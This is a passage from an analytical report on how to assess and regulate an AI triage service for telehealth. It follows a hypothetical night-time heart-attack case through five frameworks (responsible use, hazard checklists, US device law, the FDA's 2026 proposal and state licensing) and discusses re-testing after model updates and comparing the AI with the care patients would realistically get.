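After 50 conversations in the Boston study, AMIE became too slow. The team replaced its underlying model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash, expecting only a minimal loss of quality. That was reasonable for a research project in which a doctor watched every chat. But the record of no safety stops covers two systems with about 50 conversations each, and no stops in 50 conversations is consistent with a true stop rate of up to about 6%.

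A test result applies to one model with one set of instructions, settings and data. If any of these changes, the old result becomes an informed guess about the new system. Newer models are usually better on average, but an average can hide a decline in one behaviour. In Nepal and colleagues' crisis conversations, for example, newer chatbots were quicker to stop suggesting help.

Some results are more likely than others to hold after a model is updated. The finding that doctors didn't always read the transcripts has little to do with Gemini, and patients will probably go on leaving things out of their first message. A measured rate of missed emergencies is much more likely to change. The difference matters because a company that waited for trial results on its exact model could rarely update it. The last Boston patients used AMIE in November 2025, eleven months before the Lancet paper.

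Re-testing is the practical alternative. Suppose Wrenfield's product maker has 1,000 test messages, of which the old model answers 950 correctly and the new one 940. The meaning of that drop depends on how many answers changed. If 12 went from right to wrong and only two from wrong to right, a split at least that uneven would happen by chance only about 1% of the time, so the new model is probably worse. If 50 went from right to wrong and 40 the other way, a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about a third of the time, which is weak evidence of decline. Even so, the new model behaves differently on 90 messages, and a nurse should read them.

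Repeating the same questions doesn't make up for a small test. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) points out that repeats of one question are not independent evidence, and that treating them as independent can make a meaningless difference look significant. When Wrenfield tested its triage software for the hazard log, it ran 20 patients' messages ten times each. This gave a good picture of how the software varied on those messages, but the 200 runs still covered only 20 patients.

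Models can also change without notice. *GardenBench* gives models the same prompts at the same time every day to detect drift, and a complete run costs less than $50. At that price, a telehealth company has no good reason not to run a similar check on its own test messages.

Even a good set of test messages can't reveal how the software fails on kinds of messages that the set doesn't include. The set also becomes less useful if the maker keeps adjusting the software until the software passes. Nor can the set show how patients will react to a new model that writes longer replies or sounds more certain.

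For a major update, Wrenfield could run the new version in shadow beside the old one for a month and have nurses read the messages on which the two disagree. If the versions gave different advice on 3% of its roughly 190 symptom messages a week, nurses would read about six a week. Both versions could give the same wrong advice, so nurses should also read a few messages on which they agreed. If the new version does worse on emergencies, Wrenfield should keep the old one. Otherwise, it could give the new version to one patient in twenty, with a nurse reading every reply, before switching everyone over.

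## One telehealth service assessed under each framework

Suppose that Wrenfield runs configuration B as the product maker designed it, without the controls that its hazard analysis called for. At 11:40 p.m., a 61-year-old man who is having a heart attack writes to the service. He lives an hour's drive from the nearest hospital. He says that his chest has been uncomfortable since supper and that he feels slightly sick, and he blames the chilli. The software tells him to book a routine appointment, and he goes to bed.

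Many people ask for help at such hours. *Solidarity or Segregation?* (Barnhart, 2026) cites OpenAI figures showing that seven in ten health conversations with ChatGPT happen outside clinic hours, and that people in rural American communities send it about 600,000 health care messages a week. The five frameworks would have put different people in charge of preventing the bad advice the man received, and not all of them would have stopped the launch.

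### Chest discomfort at night

Wrenfield's managers would apply the responsible-use lens themselves, using any relevant evidence to judge whether this is an ethical and trustworthy way to use the software. A careful manager might recall from Pool and colleagues that the developers of the chatbot CareCall weren't sure it would recognise an emergency, notice that no nurse sees a night-time answer until the following week, and halt the launch. A manager in a hurry could list the weekly sample as human oversight and the complaints address as contestability, then launch on schedule. The lens has no threshold that would prevent this and no penalty afterwards, although the man could still sue. It also gives no estimate of how often patients like him get the wrong answer.

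Wrenfield's hazard log gave an estimate of 1.4 missed heart attacks a year, and the team rejected this version because of it. They based the estimate on local evidence from hospital letters, 20 old messages and the nurses' timetable. The version they approved, with the symptom rule and the nurse's check, runs only in working hours, so the man would have found the service closed.

That prevents the hazard in the log, which was wrong advice, but the team made no entry for a patient who gets no advice. A simple control would be to leave the symptom rule running all night, since it can show an ambulance message without a language model or a nurse. The man would have seen that message, but the woman who wrote about indigestion and tiredness would not have.

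If the controls fail, the main consequence is that Wrenfield must, under its own rule, suspend the service after a missed emergency. The method also needs staff. According to the trade magazine 24x7, the American Hospital Association warns that rural hospitals, the ones most likely to serve this man, may lack them.

Under US device law, Configuration B is a device with no obvious predicate, so its maker would need a De Novo authorisation or premarket approval before selling it. The FDA would judge the maker's tests and perhaps clinical data. Of the five approaches, only device law would have made the launch plainly illegal.

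A device reviewer could still miss what happened that night, because the maker may not know that Wrenfield's nurses go home at six. The Digital Medicine Society (DiMe) warns that performance degrades when organisations use systems in settings those systems weren't designed for, or when monitoring is too weak to detect failure early.

The FDA's August proposal would match the test to the danger better, because it rates advice about chest pain as high risk. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce wants the rating to reflect clinical urgency and the qualifications of any human reviewer. This message is extremely urgent, and nobody reviews the answer.

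The maker would have to show that the software isn't misled when a patient blames his symptoms on his supper. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA is considering whether independent bodies could maintain the test data or run parts of the assessment. The proposal isn't policy yet, so failing the assessment currently has no consequence.

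The proposal doesn't deal with distance. Someone an hour from a hospital may need to call for help on weaker signs than someone five minutes away, so one pass mark for the whole country could suit cities better than rural areas. Distance also limits what good advice can achieve. *Artificial intelligence in prehospital emergency care systems in low- and middle-income countries* points out that better diagnosis helps little where the health system can't treat the condition. Rural America is much better off, but Barnhart notes that more than 150 rural hospitals have closed or ended inpatient care since 2010.

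A licensing authority would start by requiring a clinician to approve every answer before the patient saw it. In that phase, Wrenfield would need a nurse on duty at midnight or would have to switch the software off. The danger comes when supervision loosens. If a state let the software answer alone after 250 approved messages, the number in Utah's original agreement, the state might do this before anyone had seen the software handle a heart attack. Only 20 of Wrenfield's 10,000 yearly messages about symptoms come from people having a heart attack, so there is a 61% chance that the 250 would include none (0.998²⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61).

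An authority would therefore need to count emergencies instead of messages, or add cases played by actors. Its advantage is that it could restore full supervision or end the permission the day after a failure. Whether urgency advice counts as practising medicine might depend on the state.

### Drafts and renewals

In configuration A, the man's message would wait in the inbox until eight on Wednesday morning. While it waited, he would be safe from software errors but would get no help. The frameworks mostly allow this configuration, but on different conditions. Under both the responsible-use lens and the checklists, acceptance depends on whether the nurse has time to check the draft. Licensing adds nothing because the nurse already has a licence, and she would still have no more than 90 seconds per message.

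Device law might exempt the tool for a cough but not for this message. According to Arnold & Porter, the August proposal uses part of the exemption's reasoning, because the FDA would consider whether a user knows enough to evaluate an output independently. Under the proposal, however, a nurse's knowledge would lower a device's rated risk, while the exemption takes the software out of device regulation altogether.

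The frameworks differ most on Configuration C. Suppose the man had only wanted more lisinopril. The software fails the strictest checklist because no person approves the renewal. Device law probably requires an authorisation, though the FDA is not intervening in Utah. On the FDA's proposed grid, the software's risk is higher because it acts alone, but lower because wrongly renewing a blood-pressure drug usually does limited harm.

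Only the licensing approach gives the service a way to start, and only in Utah. Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel would extend that approach. Axios' *Future of Health Care* (2026) quotes their view that the FDA's framework for drugs and devices is "ill suited to adaptive, general-purpose systems".

| | Responsible use | Checklists | Device law | FDA's 2026 proposal | Licensing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
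| Question | Is this an ethical and trustworthy use? | What could go wrong here, and how often? | Is the product safe and effective for its intended use? | Is it competent enough, given the harm it could do? | Has it earned less supervision? |
| Who answers | Wrenfield's managers | Wrenfield's safety officer and managers | The maker, then the FDA | The maker and independent graders, then the FDA | State officials, using clinicians' reviews |
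| Evidence | Anything relevant | Past messages, staffing, local tests | The maker's tests, sometimes clinical data | Benchmarks, then more realistic tests | Agreement with clinicians on supervised cases |
| After a failure | No set consequence | Wrenfield adds controls or suspends the service | No legal sale, and possible court action | None yet | Full supervision again, or no permission |
| Easily missed | How often errors occur | Patients left without advice | Wrenfield's opening hours | Distance from a hospital | Emergencies too rare to appear under supervision |
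| A: drafts | Yes, if nurses have time to check | Yes, with a nurse's sign-off | Possibly exempt for coughs, not for chest symptoms | Lower risk, if it is a device | Nothing to license |
| B: urgency advice | Doubtful at night, but no pass mark | Yes with controls, by day | Not without authorisation | High risk, with the most testing | Yes, if a clinician first approves every answer |
| C: renewals | Doubtful without a person to appeal to | No, under the strictest checklist | Probably needs authorisation | Acts alone, usually limited harm | Yes in Utah, in stages |

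### Contrasts and combinations

The man had a bad night because the model misread his message and Wrenfield had nobody awake to notice. A better model would have avoided the error, and a night nurse might have caught it. An assessor who looks only at the product will miss the lack of overnight staff, while one who looks only at its use may blame the nurses' rota for a defect that affects every customer.

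Unlike principles, legal duties bind companies that would rather not comply, but they apply only to products that meet the legal definition of a device. Selling the advice as wellness information might take it outside device law, but the responsible-use assessment wouldn't change, because the patient would still be reading the same advice about their chest. Wrenfield should therefore use the principles to decide what to avoid even where the law allows it, but shouldn't rely on them for protection against a supplier who ignores them.

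A single provider also sees too few emergencies to find a rare fault, so the maker should look for rare faults by pooling its customers' reports. The provider should check opening hours, patients' languages and ambulance routes. This division is fairly clear, although the FDA has asked how to divide monitoring among manufacturers, clinicians, health care institutions, professional societies and others, according to Arnold & Porter.

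Staged release suits common, mild complaints such as coughs, but for heart attacks it would produce evidence slowly and through harm to patients. Wrenfield could therefore release the software in stages for minor complaints, but require tests with actors playing patients before it answers anyone with chest symptoms. The software could still mistake a heart attack for indigestion and treat it as a minor complaint, so the nurse's check on reassuring answers should be the last safeguard Wrenfield removes.

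Lenz suggests that if the FDA accepted more uncertainty before sale for generative devices, it might do the same for other devices. That makes it more important to accept that uncertainty only for products whose errors show up quickly and do limited harm.

Together, the frameworks would cover most of one another's gaps. The maker would test the system on emergencies, and the FDA would examine the results. Wrenfield would then add its local hazards, and clinicians would supervise the first months of use. The responsible-use concepts would help Wrenfield decide what to tell patients and how they can object. ATA Action, a telehealth trade organisation, has asked for sandboxes run jointly by federal and state authorities (Pennic, 2026, *ATA Action Responds to FDA on Generative AI Medical Devices*). These could at least stop a state from permitting what a federal agency might later forbid.

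### The care a patient would really get

Even this combination could leave the man with nobody to ask at midnight. ATA Action argues that the FDA should compare an AI device with the care a patient would realistically receive without it. Pennic reports the group as saying that, without such a device, patients in rural, low-income and short-staffed areas often wait several months for care or receive none.

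Cities have the same problem. Bebinger (2026) describes Tammy MacDonald, who lives near Boston and needed refills of her blood-pressure medicines after her doctor died. None of the ten practices she called was taking new patients, though a few offered an appointment in a year and a half or two years. For her, configuration C would not have replaced a thorough review by a doctor who knew her.

The FDA has suggested comparing the software with an expert panel or a median clinician, but both comparisons assume that a clinician is available. According to DHInsights' *FDA floats “board exam” model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026), the agency has also considered judging the clinician and the software as a team, but that needs a clinician too.

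ATA Action has an interest in the answer, since its February submission to the health department drew on discussions with AI developers as well as clinicians. Doctronic's founders, who have a product to sell, make a similar case for their renewals. The argument is still worth testing with numbers.

The following figures are invented. Among 10,000 patients with symptoms, 200 have an emergency. A service "misses" an emergency when it advises the patient to wait.

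| Service | Emergencies missed | Emergencies with no advice | Total without the right advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse line that everyone can reach | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| AI that everyone can reach | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Nurse line that only half can reach | 5 | 100 | 105 |
| Nurse line for that half, AI for the rest | 15 | 0 | 15 |

The verdict on the same AI depends on which nurse line it is compared with. It fails against a line that everyone can reach, because it misses twice as many emergencies, but it looks far better than a line that only half can reach, leaving 20 patients without the right advice instead of 105. The option in the last row does better than replacing the nurses, because patients who can reach a nurse keep the safer service.

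The total of 105 is too high for the nurse line, because the 100 people who get no advice can still go to hospital. If 70 of them would go anyway, only 30 would stay at home and the total would fall to 35. A nurse line that reaches half its patients would have a lower total than the AI only if more than 85 of the 100 went to hospital on their own.

The totals also don't show the people whom the AI harms. Suppose the same 100 patients use the AI, which misses 10% of emergencies. Of the 30 who would have stayed at home, it correctly tells 27 to seek care, but of the 70 who would have sought care, it tells 7 to wait. If everyone follows the advice, 27 people benefit and 7 are harmed.

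Patients often don't follow such advice. In the American study of a Covid-19 triage tool, 53% of those advised to seek emergency care did not go. At that rate, about 13 of the 27 would go, while the 7 would still lose if they all waited as told. If the AI missed 20% of emergencies in this group, about 11 people would gain and 14 would lose, so the group would be better off without the AI.

A miss rate that high is plausible for people who write less fluently, own fewer home devices or have illnesses that the maker's tests barely covered. *Medical artificial intelligence and the right to health* warns that "poor quality care may be worse than no care at all" and supports medical AI only where it significantly improves outcomes. An AI can therefore fail even ATA Action's test. To pass it, the maker needs evidence of what the underserved patients would have done on their own, which a benchmark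 can't provide.

Barnhart has the opposing worry, that once the AI passes assessment, some people will get care from clinicians who use AI while others get only a chatbot. AI that appears to solve the problem could also make politicians complacent and delay spending on clinics, staff and insurance coverage. *Building health systems capable of leveraging AI* makes a related objection, that the claim that AI can bridge gaps in care is badly mismatched with the material realities of health systems.

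If half the patients get the nurse line and the rest get the AI, the invented figures give two tiers of care, with 5% of emergencies missed in the first group and 10% in the second. The second group is still better off than with no advice, if the AI performs as well for them as for everyone else. But comparing the AI with whatever care these patients have now sets the lowest standard where care is worst, so a company could sell a product to rural counties that it couldn't sell in a well-served city.

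The standard can also fall over time. If the service closes its nurse line because the AI passed, missed emergencies among the half of patients who used to reach a nurse rise from 5 to 10. The next product then only has to do better than the AI.

Barnhart would not use ChatGPT Health for triage until it reaches an established threshold of accuracy, and would put money into mobile clinics and rural training for medical students. Both are good uses of money, but neither would help the man with the chilli on the night he writes, and refusing him a service that is better than nothing would not get a clinic built.

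The two sides are partly answering different questions. The realistic comparator is the right one for deciding whether to offer the AI to people who would otherwise get no advice, but a poor one for deciding what they are owed. An authority could accept the AI for patients without a nurse line, set the nurse line's miss rate as the target, and let the permission expire unless the gap narrows. It should also forbid the provider from closing an existing nurse line because of the AI's results, and require it to report results separately for rural patients and for those with limited literacy.

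Someone also has to decide what counts as realistic. ATA Action's argument is strongest where a shortage is outside the provider's control, as it was for MacDonald. Wrenfield chose to employ nurses only from eight to six and to leave its inbox open all night, and without that inbox the man might have phoned for an ambulance. The company shouldn't get credit for narrowing a gap it created. It could afford to keep the symptom rule running and could probably contract with an out-of-hours nurse line, so its night-time software should have to match the care those would provide.
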